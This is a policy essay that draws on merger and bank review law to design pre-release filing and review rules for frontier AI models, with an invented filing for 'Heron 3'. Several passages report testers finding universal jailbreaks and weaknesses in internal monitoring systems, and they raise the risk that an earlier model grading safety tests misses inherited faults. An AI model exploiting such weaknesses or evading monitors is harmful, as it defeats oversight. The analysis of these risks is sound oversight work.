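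Release type is therefore more useful for deciding how strict the other tests should be. It is reasonable to set a lower capability threshold for published weights than for a hosted model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The second-strictest bank category similarly has a lower asset threshold for banks that do a lot of business across borders. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for release type by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had offered a model only through its own servers could need to file a new report before publishing the weights, even if it had not changed the model.

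### Models that keep changing

Substantial modification is the hardest part of any definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, it means a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing weights, adding a feature, and letting customers fine-tune the model. This definition is somewhat circular, because a developer needs some idea of the risk to know whether it must assess the risk. It also focuses on deployment, so a developer that retrained a model to be much better at hacking, but offered it through the same app with the same features, might argue that it had not changed how the model was deployed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, and would need to close that gap.

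A rule that judges each update separately can also miss gains that build up over several small updates. Suppose a developer must report any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 points. It could release five updates worth four points each without having to report, although the model's score would have risen by 20 points. If the rule instead compared each update with the last version the developer reported, the third update would trigger a report because the total gain would have reached 12 points.

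Merger law solved a similar problem decades ago. The agencies add the shares a buyer already holds to those it is about to buy, so splitting a purchase does not avoid a filing. After filing, the buyer can keep adding to its stake for five years without filing again, until it reaches the next of several fixed thresholds, such as $267.8 million in shares or half of the target's voting stock. The buyer therefore knows in advance which purchases will require a new filing. Model developers would benefit from similar thresholds, but these would have to be based on test scores or tuning compute, which are less clear-cut measures than a count of shares.

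A rule that held back every significant change would also delay repairs that should never have to wait, such as the new classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 before restoring access. I think the most workable arrangement would have large developers file separately for a new model or a large increase in ability, as with a merger, and list smaller updates in a regular report, like a bank's quarterly statement.

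Even that would miss some risks. De Mooy argues that important abilities increasingly come from systems of several models that share tools and memory. A company could assemble such a system without training anything, and any trigger based on a single model would miss it.

### Four models

The differences are easier to see with invented examples, using a capability test for hacking.

- Model A is new and large. Its developer, with $8 billion in annual revenue, trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations and will host it.
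- Model B is an older hosted model from a company with $700 million in revenue. Its original training took 9 × 10^25 operations and heavy tuning has since added 2 × 10^25. It fell below the hacking threshold before the tuning and is above it now.
- Model C is a small distilled model, meaning that its developer trained it to imitate the outputs of a larger one. This took 2 × 10^24 operations. The developer is a start-up with $20 million in revenue, and the hosted model is above the hacking threshold.
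- Model D will have published weights. A company with $2 billion in revenue trained it with 5 × 10^25 operations. It is just below the hacking threshold, but a competent outsider could retrain it to exceed that.

| Trigger used alone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | Yes, halfway through tuning | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | Yes, from the original training | No | Yes |
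| Annual revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hacking test | Yes | Only after tuning | Yes | No, unless testers retrain it |
| Published weights | No | No | No | Yes |

Model A meets every trigger except release type, and its developer would know before training began that it would cross the two compute thresholds. Model B crosses the American compute threshold only if the law counts compute used for later tuning, as California's does. By the time it crosses, the public has been using an earlier version for some time, so a notice tied only to first release would come too late to be useful.

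Model C is the most worrying case, because only the hacking test catches it. Its own training took a fiftieth of the compute that the American threshold requires, and the definition in the FRONTIER Act does not mention the compute behind the larger model it imitates. The bill's emergency powers do cover such models, and the drafters could have covered them in the definition too.

Whether the company must file notice for Model D depends on how testers examine it. If they test it only as released, the company may publish it without notice, and someone else could make it dangerous within days.

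### A public number, then a test

No single trigger works well for all four models, which is a reason to combine triggers. De Mooy recommends a published screen followed by tests of dangerous capabilities, with checks for later changes and for the type of release. A developer above the screen would send a short notice and test the model. The developer would have to submit a full filing only if the model met the capability threshold.

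The weakness of such a rule is that it never tests models that fall below the screen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of dangerous models exceed the screen and the test identifies 90% of those. The rule then catches 63% of dangerous models. A perfect test would raise this to only 70%, while lowering the screen so that 95% of dangerous models exceed it would raise it to about 86%, even with the original test. The agencies' neglect of newly exempt mergers after 2001 suggests that the problem is real. A low screen is tolerable if the first notice is short, and Wollmann proposes a simpler form for small mergers for the same reason.

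A screen of 10^25 operations would include A, B and D. To include C, the law could add any model built from, or trained largely on the outputs of, a model that had already met the capability threshold. The start-up would need to know which models had met it, so the government would have to publish a list or answer enquiries quickly. For D, the test would have to include a reasonable attempt at retraining.

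Under this rule, most developers would know early that they might have to file, but not whether they would. It would require more work from the government than a compute threshold alone, because someone has to maintain the tests and decide borderline cases, but I would still prefer it. The screen should start low, and the agency should be able to raise or lower it.

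## What a filing should contain

A filing should give officials enough information to pick out the few cases that deserve a closer look, without making every filer do the work of a full investigation. Merger law does this in two stages. Every filer completes a fairly short form, and a few later receive a second request for much more information.

### The standard form

The FTC wrote the merger form in 1978 and changed it only slightly until 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), lists what the form covers. Filers name the companies involved, describe the deal and state how much of the target the buyer will hold. They attach annual reports and financial statements, break down their revenue by industry and product, and list their main shareholders and shareholdings. If both companies earn revenue in the same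 industry, they must also give geographic information about that industry and list the buyer's recent acquisitions in it.

A company can take most of this from its existing records. The form only has to support the decision whether to investigate further. From 2001 to 2020, about 3% of filings led to a second request. But revenue tables are a weak basis even for that decision. They can show that two companies both rent out uniforms, but not whether customers use one company's offer to get a lower price from the other.

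### Documents written before the filing

Item 4(c) of the form helps fill this gap. Filers submit studies, analyses and reports that officers or directors wrote or received to evaluate the deal, if these discuss competition, competitors, markets or market shares. A 2011 amendment added some documents by outside advisers, such as investment bankers.

These papers are useful because people wrote them to help the company decide on the deal, before it had to answer a regulator. An executive who wants a board to spend $500 million has to explain how the deal will make money, and may say plainly that it will remove a rival or allow higher prices. If the analysis is wrong, the company loses money. When lawyers later draft answers for a regulator, the company has a strong incentive to describe the same market as crowded and the rival as unimportant.

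In 2007 the chief executive of the grocery chain Whole Foods told his board that buying its rival Wild Oats would help it avoid price wars in several cities. The FTC used the message in its case against the deal. But executives also exaggerate to win over a board, so reviewers have to check such statements against other evidence. The trial judge refused to stop the merger, and an appeals court reversed his decision only after the deal had closed.

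### The expanded form of 2025

In 2023 the FTC proposed adding 34 categories of information to the premerger notification form. It argued that corporate structures and investment strategies had changed so much that officials could no longer tell who would make competitive decisions after a merger. Hundreds of commenters urged it to withdraw or rewrite the proposal. The FTC cut the list to about 20 categories and adopted the rule unanimously in October 2024. The new form took effect on 10 February 2025.

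Filers now had to explain in writing why they were merging, where their businesses overlapped and what they supplied to each other. The rule also extended the demand for internal documents to the papers of whoever supervised the deal team, even if that person was not an officer or director, and to some ordinary business plans and reports on competition not written for the merger. The estimated average time to complete a filing rose from 37 hours to 105.

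The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule on 12 February 2026. The HSR Act lets the FTC require only what is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws, and the court read those words to mean that a rule's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs. It relied partly on an appeals court decision striking down a rule that required fishing boats to carry GPS trackers, because the government already had the information from cheaper reports.

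The court used the government's own cost estimate of 68 extra hours per filing at $583 an hour. That comes to $39,644 per filing, or about $139 million a year across 3,515 filings. The Chamber thought the true figure was much higher, but the court did not need to settle that, because it found the benefits unproven.

The FTC had claimed that the new form would help it catch harmful mergers that the old one missed. When the court asked for an example, the agency's lawyer could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The agency also cited a study of hospital mergers that went through the filing process and later led to higher prices. But the FTC had issued second requests in those cases, so the old form had been enough to flag them for closer review. The FTC failed at a later stage, because it lacked resources or strong evidence, or made a mistake.

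The agency also claimed that better filings would save its staff time. The court replied that about 92% of reported mergers need no investigation, so most filers would bear the cost for little or no benefit. It found that the FTC had not adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives.

The FTC has a reasonable answer to part of this. An agency can't easily list cases it never noticed, and the FTC's lawyers called the demand for an example "an insanely lofty standard". The new form's cost is also small relative to the deals, at about 0.03% of the value of the smallest one that companies must now report. The form would have covered its cost by preventing one or two more mergers a year like the money-transfer merger, if the savings from each were similar to Baer's estimate for that case ($15 million to $30 million a year) and lasted five years.

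But the FTC needed some evidence that this would happen, and it had decades of files to search. It said it had compared past filings and found information that would have changed its decisions, but did not identify the mergers or the missing information. The court therefore seems right about the evidence the FTC offered, though its decision does not show that the old form is good enough.

The appeals court refused on 19 March to suspend the ruling, so the old form came back. Later that month the FTC and DOJ issued the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*. They still consider the old form insufficient, and had received more than 3,000 filings on the expanded one. They asked which items had helped, which kinds of deal could safely skip some of them, and whether fewer needless second requests would make up for the extra work. They also asked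 for the evidence the court had found missing, namely examples of harmful mergers that had escaped close review before 2025 and the information that would have exposed them.

The appeal has been on hold since May, and the FTC told the court that it expected to propose a new rule by the end of 2026. In *The HSR rollercoaster*, the law firm A&O Shearman predicts that a narrower form will take effect in early to mid-2028. The firm doubts that the agencies will again ask every filer for ordinary business documents, since they can go back to requesting them case by case.

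The objection about cost is much weaker for AI models. If 20 models a year needed a full filing, and each filing took 105 hours at the same hourly rate, the total would be about $1.2 million. Even if every filing took ten times as long, developers would together spend about $12 million, which is little for companies that train frontier models. A capability test would also exempt most harmless models from filing. The objection about evidence still applies, though. The agency should record which answers changed a decision, so it can defend those questions and drop the rest.

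### A first-stage filing for a model

If the law uses a compute screen followed by a capability test, the developer could send the first three items below as an early notice during training, and complete the rest if the model meets the capability threshold.

The filing should begin with the developer's name, the model's version, and any earlier model it was built or distilled from. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file is altered. Officials could then check whether the company released the version they reviewed. The FTC has a similar problem when companies restructure a merger late in an investigation, because the documents it holds describe the original deal. A developer that retrains its model after filing should send the new fingerprint and state which test results no longer apply.

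A named executive should sign the filing. Anthropic has proposed something similar in its transparency framework. Each company would name an officer responsible for its safety policy and confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had put the policy into practice.

The second item is the planned release dates for partners and for the public, along with the form of release. Officials need to know whether the company will host the model or publish its weights, and whether customers may fine-tune it. The third item is training compute, divided into pretraining and later tuning. For a distilled model, the developer should include the compute used to train the larger model, if it knows the figure. Rounded numbers are enough, and they reveal less to a competitor if the filing leaks.

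Capability results are harder to standardise because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement or even cyber and biological capability. A score means little on its own, so the developer should say which test it used, what tools the model had, how long the model could work on each task and how many attempts it made. The developer should also test the previous model in the same way, because a large jump is informative even if the test is imperfect. Requiring test results is safer under the First Amendment than requiring predictions of harm.

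The filing should list the model's main safeguards and report how well they withstood attack. The number of attacks testers tried, how many succeeded and who carried them out would help a reviewer much more than a statement such as "We trained the model to refuse dangerous requests."

The developer should then list known failures that it has not fixed. The form should describe the kinds of failure that count, with examples, because a word such as "critical" leaves too much room for argument. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the Institute for Security and Technology noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. For each failure, the developer should also say whether models already on the market behave the same way. Anthropic published such a comparison for Fable 5 only after the Commerce Department had restricted the model.

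Internal use needs its own item, since employees may have worked with the model for months. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that California's law and the EU Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use but don't specify what it should contain. They suggest asking what tasks the models perform, roughly how many employees have access, and whether the models work for minutes, hours or days without human direction. Developers could answer these questions easily, and officials could use the answers to judge how much harm an undetected fault could already have done.

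The filing should state how many people can copy the model's weights, whether an outsider has tested the protections, and whether anyone has stolen the weights or tried to. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule also covered cybersecurity measures, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A first-stage filing should not include a detailed plan of the defences, because it would be very useful to a thief.

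The last item, like Item 4(c) in merger filings, covers documents that helped the company make its own decision. The developer should attach any document that its officers or directors wrote or received to help them decide whether to release the model, if it discusses the model's dangers, safeguards or launch timing. This would normally include the memo recommending release and any written objections. The documents might show that a safety team had asked for more time, or that a competitor's launch had determined the release date.

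Some executives will put less in writing once they know that officials may read their documents. Merging companies have had the same incentive since 1978, and their documents are still useful, presumably because it is hard for a large organisation to make an expensive decision without writing down the reasons. A small developer may make the decision in a conversation and have no memo to submit. In that case, the responsible executive should write a short account of who made the decision and what objections people raised, though reviewers should give it less weight than an internal memo because the company wrote it for them.

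### What can wait for a second stage

Some information is too bulky or too sensitive to demand from every company. Complete test transcripts, training data, source code, staff interviews, ordinary research reports and the detailed design of the safeguards belong in a second stage. Reviewers should have to link each request to a specific answer in the first filing, which would help keep the second stage from becoming a general search of the company.

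Direct testing should be part of the second stage, because a developer may not know its own weaknesses and so could not describe them in writing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their protections. Separately, a member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

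Senator Warner's bill would go further and give the NSA the weights of every covered model. The government doesn't need the weights for most tests. Testers can learn a great deal by connecting to the model on the developer's computers, provided they can use a version without refusals and filters, see any reasoning the model produces, and try some fine-tuning. With only the public version, they would measure the model's abilities and its safeguards together, and could not tell what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

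Officials still have two good reasons to want the weights. Some tests are classified, and officials may be unwilling to send secret questions to a company's servers, for example about flaws in military software. Some research also requires examining the numbers inside a model while it runs, though a developer could allow that on its own premises.

However, every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and a theft from the government could do more harm than the review prevents. Developers should therefore normally give officials access to the model, and provide a copy of the weights only for classified tests that officials cannot run any other way. The government should keep that copy on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards. The risk of theft matters much less when the developer is about to publish the weights, since they would stay secret for only a few more weeks.

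### Reporting how AI helped to build the model

Some people want developers to tell the government how they use existing models to build new ones. CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* describes the underlying disagreement among observers over whether this is the beginning of a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, or researchers using ordinary software tools.

The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. ARI modeled this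 schedule on the quarterly and urgent reports that American public companies file with the securities regulator.

The main measure in each report would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work, broken down by type of research. Developers could supplement this with their own estimates, such as how many hours a researcher would have needed for the same work. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to step in before the company used the output.

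In October, ARI also proposed requiring large developers to report how much of the work on new models their own AI does, according to PYMNTS (*AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). DiMolfetta connected the proposal to the work of Jay Clayton's task force (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

The figures for human review are probably the most useful part of ARI's plan. Suppose AI agents make 2,000 changes a week to a company's training code, and employees check 400 of them, or 20%. Three months later the agents make 20,000 changes a week and employees still check 400, which is now only 2%. A company could reach this point without deciding to reduce oversight, and outside officials could learn of it only from these figures.

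The compute figure is harder to interpret. An agent can use a lot of computing power on a week of failed experiments and contribute nothing, while a suggestion that saves months of work might use almost none. Companies would also disagree about whether work is "autonomous" if an employee checks it once a day. ARI would leave the measurement rules to a regulator, and the figures would mean little until those rules were written. Even then, tracking one company's figures over time would be more reliable than comparing companies.

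Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in automated research, but Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to speed up too. ARI's version largely avoids this pressure by keeping the filings confidential and requiring public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

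The case for such reports is good, but most of their content belongs in a quarterly report rather than a model filing, because it describes how a company works over time and is little help in judging whether a particular model is dangerous. The model filing needs only two facts from this area: how much of the AI-written training code a person reviewed, and whether an earlier model produced training data for the new one or graded its safety tests. A fault in the earlier model could pass into the new one through the data, and the earlier model might then fail to detect it when grading.

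### A filled-in example

The table shows a first-stage filing for an invented model, Heron 3, from an invented company, Tarnbrook Labs. The company filed on 13 April.

| Item | Tarnbrook's answer |
|---|---|
| Identity | Heron 3, version 3.0.2, a new model; fingerprint of the weights attached; signed by the chief technology officer |
| Release | 20 partners on 4 May, the public on 1 June; hosted only; no customer fine-tuning |
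| Training compute | 2.6 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.5 × 10^26 for tuning, 3.1 × 10^26 in total |
| Capability results | Broke into 22 of 40 simulated company networks, with standard hacking tools, one attempt per network and eight hours for each; the threshold is 20, and Heron 2 managed nine |
| Safeguards | A classifier that blocks hacking requests; outside testers tried 400 attacks and three succeeded |
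| Known failures | The classifier is less reliable in long sessions; fix planned for July; other companies' models not yet tested for comparison |
| Internal use | Since 2 February, by about 600 employees, mainly for coding and experiments; works for up to 12 hours without direction |
| AI's part in development | Employees reviewed 25% of AI-written changes to the training code; Heron 2 graded half of the safety tests |
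| Security of weights | 35 employees can copy them, each with a colleague's approval; outside test in January; no known theft |
| Internal documents | Memo of 9 April to the chief executive recommending release; reply from the head of security |

A reviewer who saw only the first nine answers might be fairly comfortable. Heron 3 is above the hacking threshold, but fewer than 1% of the attacks got past its classifier, and the company has disclosed a weakness it plans to fix.

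The internal documents are more worrying. In the reply, the head of security reports that testers also tried 60 attacks spread over sessions of more than two hours. Nine succeeded, a rate of 15%, which is about 20 times the rate in the main test. She asked the company to delay the launch or limit session length. In the memo recommending release, the arguments against both are that a competitor is expected to launch in mid-May and that customers want the model for long tasks.

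Nothing in the form was false, but "less reliable in long sessions" did not show how large the problem was. The reviewer can now send a narrow second-stage request for the transcripts of the 60 attacks and for access to the model with and without its classifier. Because Heron 2 graded half of the safety tests, the reviewer should also ask a person to regrade a sample. The reviewer does not need a copy of the weights for any of this. Tarnbrook might settle the matter sooner by limiting sessions to two hours until the repair is ready and sending the reviewer new results with that limit in place.

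## How long government may take, and what happens when time runs out

The reviewer who spotted the objection in Tarnbrook's filing has little time to follow it up. The company filed on 13 April and plans to give Heron 3 to partners on 4 May. A law on advance notice must specify how long officials can delay such a launch, and whether the company may go ahead if they have not finished their review by then.

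### The merger clock

Under the HSR Act, the 30-day waiting period starts when both agencies have received completed forms from the buyer and the seller, or from the buyer alone in a tender offer. A company that cannot complete its form can still start the period by filing what it has and explaining why the rest is missing, according to the U.S. Code (2011). If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period ends on the next working day.

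Either side can ask for early termination. The agencies granted about three-quarters of these requests in the years before 2021. They must publish a notice in the Federal Register when they grant one, so companies that want to keep a deal confidential have a reason not to ask.

A buyer that withdraws its filing to restart the clock, as Cintas did, pays no second fee if it refiles within two business days, according to Torys' *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Codifies Hart-Scott-Rodino Withdrawal and Refiling Procedure* (2013). It can do this only once. It must withdraw before the waiting period expires and before a second request arrives, according to the FTC's *Withdraw and Refile Procedures Tip Sheet* (2025). The FTC also asks companies to tell staff early if they plan to refile, because staff usually spend the last days of the period preparing second requests, time they could use to investigate.

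In 2000 Congress lengthened the wait after companies comply with a second request from 20 days to 30, and only a federal court can extend it. A company that finds the request too burdensome can appeal to a senior official who is not responsible for the case. But the Act sets no deadline for complying, so this stage of the review lasts as long as the companies take to produce the material, unless the agency ends it sooner. Petrizzi and Johnson, writing as FTC staff, note that an agency may drop its investigation before the companies have finished.

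The agencies often want more than 30 days to read what they receive, which can run to millions of documents, so they ask the companies to sign a timing agreement. In the FTC (2019) template, the companies promise not to close the deal for 60 to 90 days after certifying compliance. They also promise to give 30 days' notice before they certify and again before they close. The legal waiting period still ends after 30 days, and any further delay depends on the companies' promise. The template does not bind the commissioners, who can still challenge the deal after the agreed time has run out.

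Companies sign timing agreements partly because staff may agree to search fewer employees' files. Refusing is also risky, since the FTC warns that parties who limit its staff's time may lose their chance to meet the commissioners. Even so, many companies dealing with the Justice Department had begun to comply in full without an agreement, leaving the department only 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* (2026).

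In July 2026 the Justice Department published a new model agreement in response. It reduced the promised delay from 90 days to 60 and added an optional fast track, in which the companies first produce the files most likely to decide the matter. They can meet senior officials within 21 days of doing so. Within another 14 days, the department tells them whether it will close the case, narrow the request or demand everything. These 35 days begin only when the first set of files is complete, and the agreement sets no deadline for completing it.

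### How long the long reviews last

The government's two periods nominally add up to 60 days, but a merger that draws a second request takes most of a year. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's count of publicly disclosed cases, found that investigations ending in the first half of 2026 lasted an average of 9.1 months. The average was regularly under eight months before 2015 and had passed 12 by 2025. Of the 16 investigations that ended in early 2026, 14 ended with the deal cleared to close, about half of them after a settlement.

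Dechert, another law firm, counts only what it calls significant investigations and gets a similar result. *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports an average of 9.9 months and a median of 10.8 for the nine investigations that ended in the same half-year. It advises companies to plan for about 10 months, plus another six to 12 if they want to be able to fight the agency in court. Both firms count from roughly when the companies announce the deal, so the totals include some weeks before filing.

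Most of the extra time goes on collecting documents, refiling and waiting under timing agreements. To keep reviews short, a law therefore has to limit what officials can ask for, or how often they can ask, as well as the government's reading time. A model developer could not plan around a ten-month review, because its model might be out of date by the end.

### When the agencies do nothing

If a waiting period ends and no court has ordered otherwise, the companies may complete the deal. Under the Act, the agencies may still sue at any later time, even if they did not object during the waiting period.

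Antitrust agencies seldom sue to undo a merger they have already reviewed. One exception is Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which the FTC investigated and allowed in 2012. Eight years later it sued to make Facebook sell Instagram, and a judge ruled for the company in November 2025. The case suggests that the right to sue later is a poor substitute for acting before a merger closes.

In 2021 the agencies tested this arrangement in two ways. In February they suspended early termination, citing an "unprecedented volume" of filings and a difficult change of administration, according to Covington's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Periods Temporarily Suspended* (2021). The suspension was supposed to be temporary. It lasted four years, as these figures from the FTC and DOJ show:

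| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Requests for early termination | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 911 | 265 |

The surge cannot explain all of this. Filings had returned to normal by fiscal year 2023, when the agencies granted no requests. They resumed the practice in February 2025, but granted only 29% of requests that fiscal year. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) points out that the year includes several months before they resumed, so the rate may still be rising.

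In August 2021, the FTC began sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. The letters said that the investigation remained open, that the agency might later find the deal unlawful, and that companies that closed anyway did so at their own risk. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) advised clients that the letters created no new legal risk by themselves and that challenges after closing had been extremely rare.

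Wilson (2021), an FTC commissioner, objected to the letters in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*. She described the HSR Act as a compromise in which companies accept delay, paperwork and expense in return for "repose", meaning reasonable confidence that the government will leave the finished deal alone. Some companies told the agencies about deals they did not have to report, to get that confidence. Wilson argued that the letters would make companies accept the same burdens and still face uncertainty. She doubted that the number of filings was the real reason for the letters, because filings had averaged 273 a month over the previous year, compared with 359 in the late 1990s. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since the lower threshold of the 1990s brought in many small deals. Her suggestion that an agency short of staff should ask Congress for money was stronger.

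An AI reviewer would probably face the same temptation, especially if several developers filed in the same month. Officials have to find time to grant early termination, so they are likely to stop granting it when they are busiest. A law could reduce this risk by requiring officials to end the wait once they have finished their planned tests and have no open questions. They should not have to publish a notice, because that could reveal an unannounced model.

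### Bank applications can stall

Most bank mergers are exempt from HSR filing because they already need a banking agency's approval. A bank generally cannot go ahead just because a deadline has passed. The one partial exception is the Bank Holding Company Act, which treats an application as approved if the Federal Reserve does not act within 91 days of receiving the complete record. However, the Federal Reserve can keep asking questions, and the record is not complete until it has the answers. A 1994 law requires the banking agencies to decide within a year of receiving a completed application, but the applicant can waive that limit, and a bank that hopes for approval has little choice but to do so if its regulator wants more time.

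M&T Bank agreed to buy Hudson City Bancorp in August 2012. The Federal Reserve found weaknesses in M&T's controls against money laundering and did not approve the purchase until September 2015. In May 2023, Toronto-Dominion Bank and First Horizon abandoned their merger, 14 months after announcing it, because they did not know when regulators would approve it. For the companies, the delay had the same result as a formal refusal, though no agency had issued one.

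A bank that gets approval has more certainty than a company that has only waited out the HSR period. The Justice Department normally has 30 days after the approval to sue. If it doesn't sue in that time and the banks merge, it can no longer challenge the merger itself under most of antitrust law. In that respect, the banking rules provide Wilson's repose better than the HSR Act does.

What starts the review period matters as much as how long it lasts. For a model, the period should start when the developer has completed the form and given testers working access. Officials could have three working days to identify anything missing, after which the filing would count as complete. The GPT-5.6 review had no such starting point.

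### What testers can learn in 21, 30 or 90 days

Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA 21 days with a model, and Executive Order 14409 offers up to 30. The draft that President Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed up to 90. Companies objected that this would slow their releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

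Three weeks is long enough to measure many abilities. In Tarnbrook's hacking test, Heron 3 had eight hours on each of 40 networks, but testers can run 40 copies at once and finish in a day. They could repeat the test with better tools and more attempts, then spend two weeks attacking the safeguards. The METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems in three weeks.

Repairs are harder to fit within a time limit. Anthropic needed 19 days in June to build a new classifier, settle with the government and restore Fable 5. If testers find a similar flaw on day 15, the developer has six days left under a 21-day limit and 15 under a 30-day limit. Both are less than 19 days, though 15 might be enough for a simple repair and one new round of tests.

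With 90 days, testers could try several repairs. They could also compare how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model. Such studies cannot be hurried much, because organisers have to recruit the novices, train them and wait for the experiments to finish. Testers would still not learn everything that millions of users might discover, or what the model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

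The chance of finding a hidden flaw depends on staff as well as time. Suppose a team would need 60 days on average to find a particular flaw, and is equally likely to find it on any day that it is still looking. Its chance of finding the flaw within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 30% after 21 days, 39% after 30 and 78% after 90. If a team twice the size could halve the average to 30 days, its chance within a 30-day review would rise to 63%. Hiring more testers would achieve much of what a longer wait would, without delaying the release, though it would help less with laboratory studies.

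A 90-day wait for every model also seems too long at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so reviewers would still have been testing one model when the next was ready. A shorter wait, with a second stage for some models, would cause less delay. If 20 models a year waited 30 days and three of them waited another 30, the delays would total 690 days, compared with 1,800 if all 20 waited 90 days. Developers could also avoid much of the delay from a fixed wait by planning for it. King & Spalding already suggests that developers near the threshold in Warner's bill add a period of federal access to their launch schedules.

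### Amodei's proposed wait before internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The draft order has similar time limits, but Amodei's wait applies to work inside the company. A developer could obey every rule on release and still let a new model write training code for its successor from the first day.

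The two waits would start at different times. Tarnbrook's employees began using Heron 3 on 2 February. If an internal wait had started that day, the company could not have used the model to develop its successor until 3 April under a 60-day rule, or 3 May under a 90-day rule. The 90-day wait would have ended one day before the planned launch to partners. The release review could therefore have happened mostly during the internal wait, and testers could have used the earlier weeks for slow studies without delaying any customer.

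A longer wait is easier to justify before a developer uses a model to help build its successor than before release, because a hidden fault could pass into the next model before anyone noticed it. But the developer would lose research time, which may be worth more to it than a few weeks of sales. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because officials can see when a product goes on sale but would need the company's records to know whether engineers had used a model on its successor. The law would also have to define "much stronger", perhaps by comparing the model with its predecessor on agreed tests.

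### Two timelines for Heron 3

If the law copied the HSR periods, developers would wait 30 days before any outside release. Officials could make one second-stage request, and the developer would then wait up to 30 more days after answering it. The middle column assumes the head of security raised no objection. The last column uses the memo and reply from Tarnbrook's filing.

| Date | Without a second stage | With a second stage |
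|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Filing complete and testers have access; 30 days begin | The same |
| 29 April | Tests agree with Tarnbrook's results | Officials request transcripts of the long-session attacks and access without the classifier |
| 1 May | Officials end the wait early | Wait continues |
| 4 May | Partners get the model | Planned launch to partners does not happen |
| 8 May | Partners are using the model | Tarnbrook completes its answer; a further 30 days begin |
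| 1 June | Public release, as planned | Planned public release does not happen |
| 7 June | Model is on the market | Wait ends if nobody has extended it |
| 8 June | Model is on the market | Partners get the model |
| 6 July | Model is on the market | Public release |

Without a second stage, the review does not delay Tarnbrook, but only because officials end it early. Otherwise the wait would run to 13 May and delay the partners by ten days. A second stage would delay both launches by five weeks.

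Tarnbrook could recover most of that time by skipping the partner stage and releasing Heron 3 to everyone on 8 June, a week behind schedule. That would be a bad outcome, because a limited release helps find problems. The law could discourage it by letting officials allow a small group of partners to use the model during the second stage. Tarnbrook could also offer to fix the problem by limiting sessions to two hours. If it did so and sent new results on 12 May, testers might confirm them within a week and end the wait on 19 May. The partners would then get the model on 20 May, 16 days late.

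### Should release follow by default?

Under the HSR model, Tarnbrook could release Heron 3 on 8 June even if officials had not read any of the transcripts. The main argument for this rule is that it makes the government bear the consequences of its delay. If a company needs consent, an official who is unsure can always ask another question, and nobody outside will know whether it was necessary. With a fixed end date, the agency has to decide what is important and either act or let the release proceed.

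De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, followed by release by default. To keep restricting a model after that, officials would have to name their legal authority and give reasons. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Officials would have to explain each outcome in writing, based on published standards. These rules would have helped OpenAI in June, when it did not know what would end its review.

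The case against the rule is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them. If an overwhelmed agency let the deadline pass without reviewing a model, the release would be as irreversible as that of a model that had passed every test.

A deadline also gives the filer a reason to hold back fixes until the end. In the Surmodics case, the companies did not propose selling part of the business until four months after the FTC had sued, and weeks after the main period for gathering evidence had closed. The judge still considered the offer. A&O Shearman notes that the agencies cannot extend the waiting period when companies restructure a deal so late, and that they are considering whether to require a new filing. A developer could similarly send a retrained model on day 28 of a 30-day review, leaving testers two days to check whether the fix worked.

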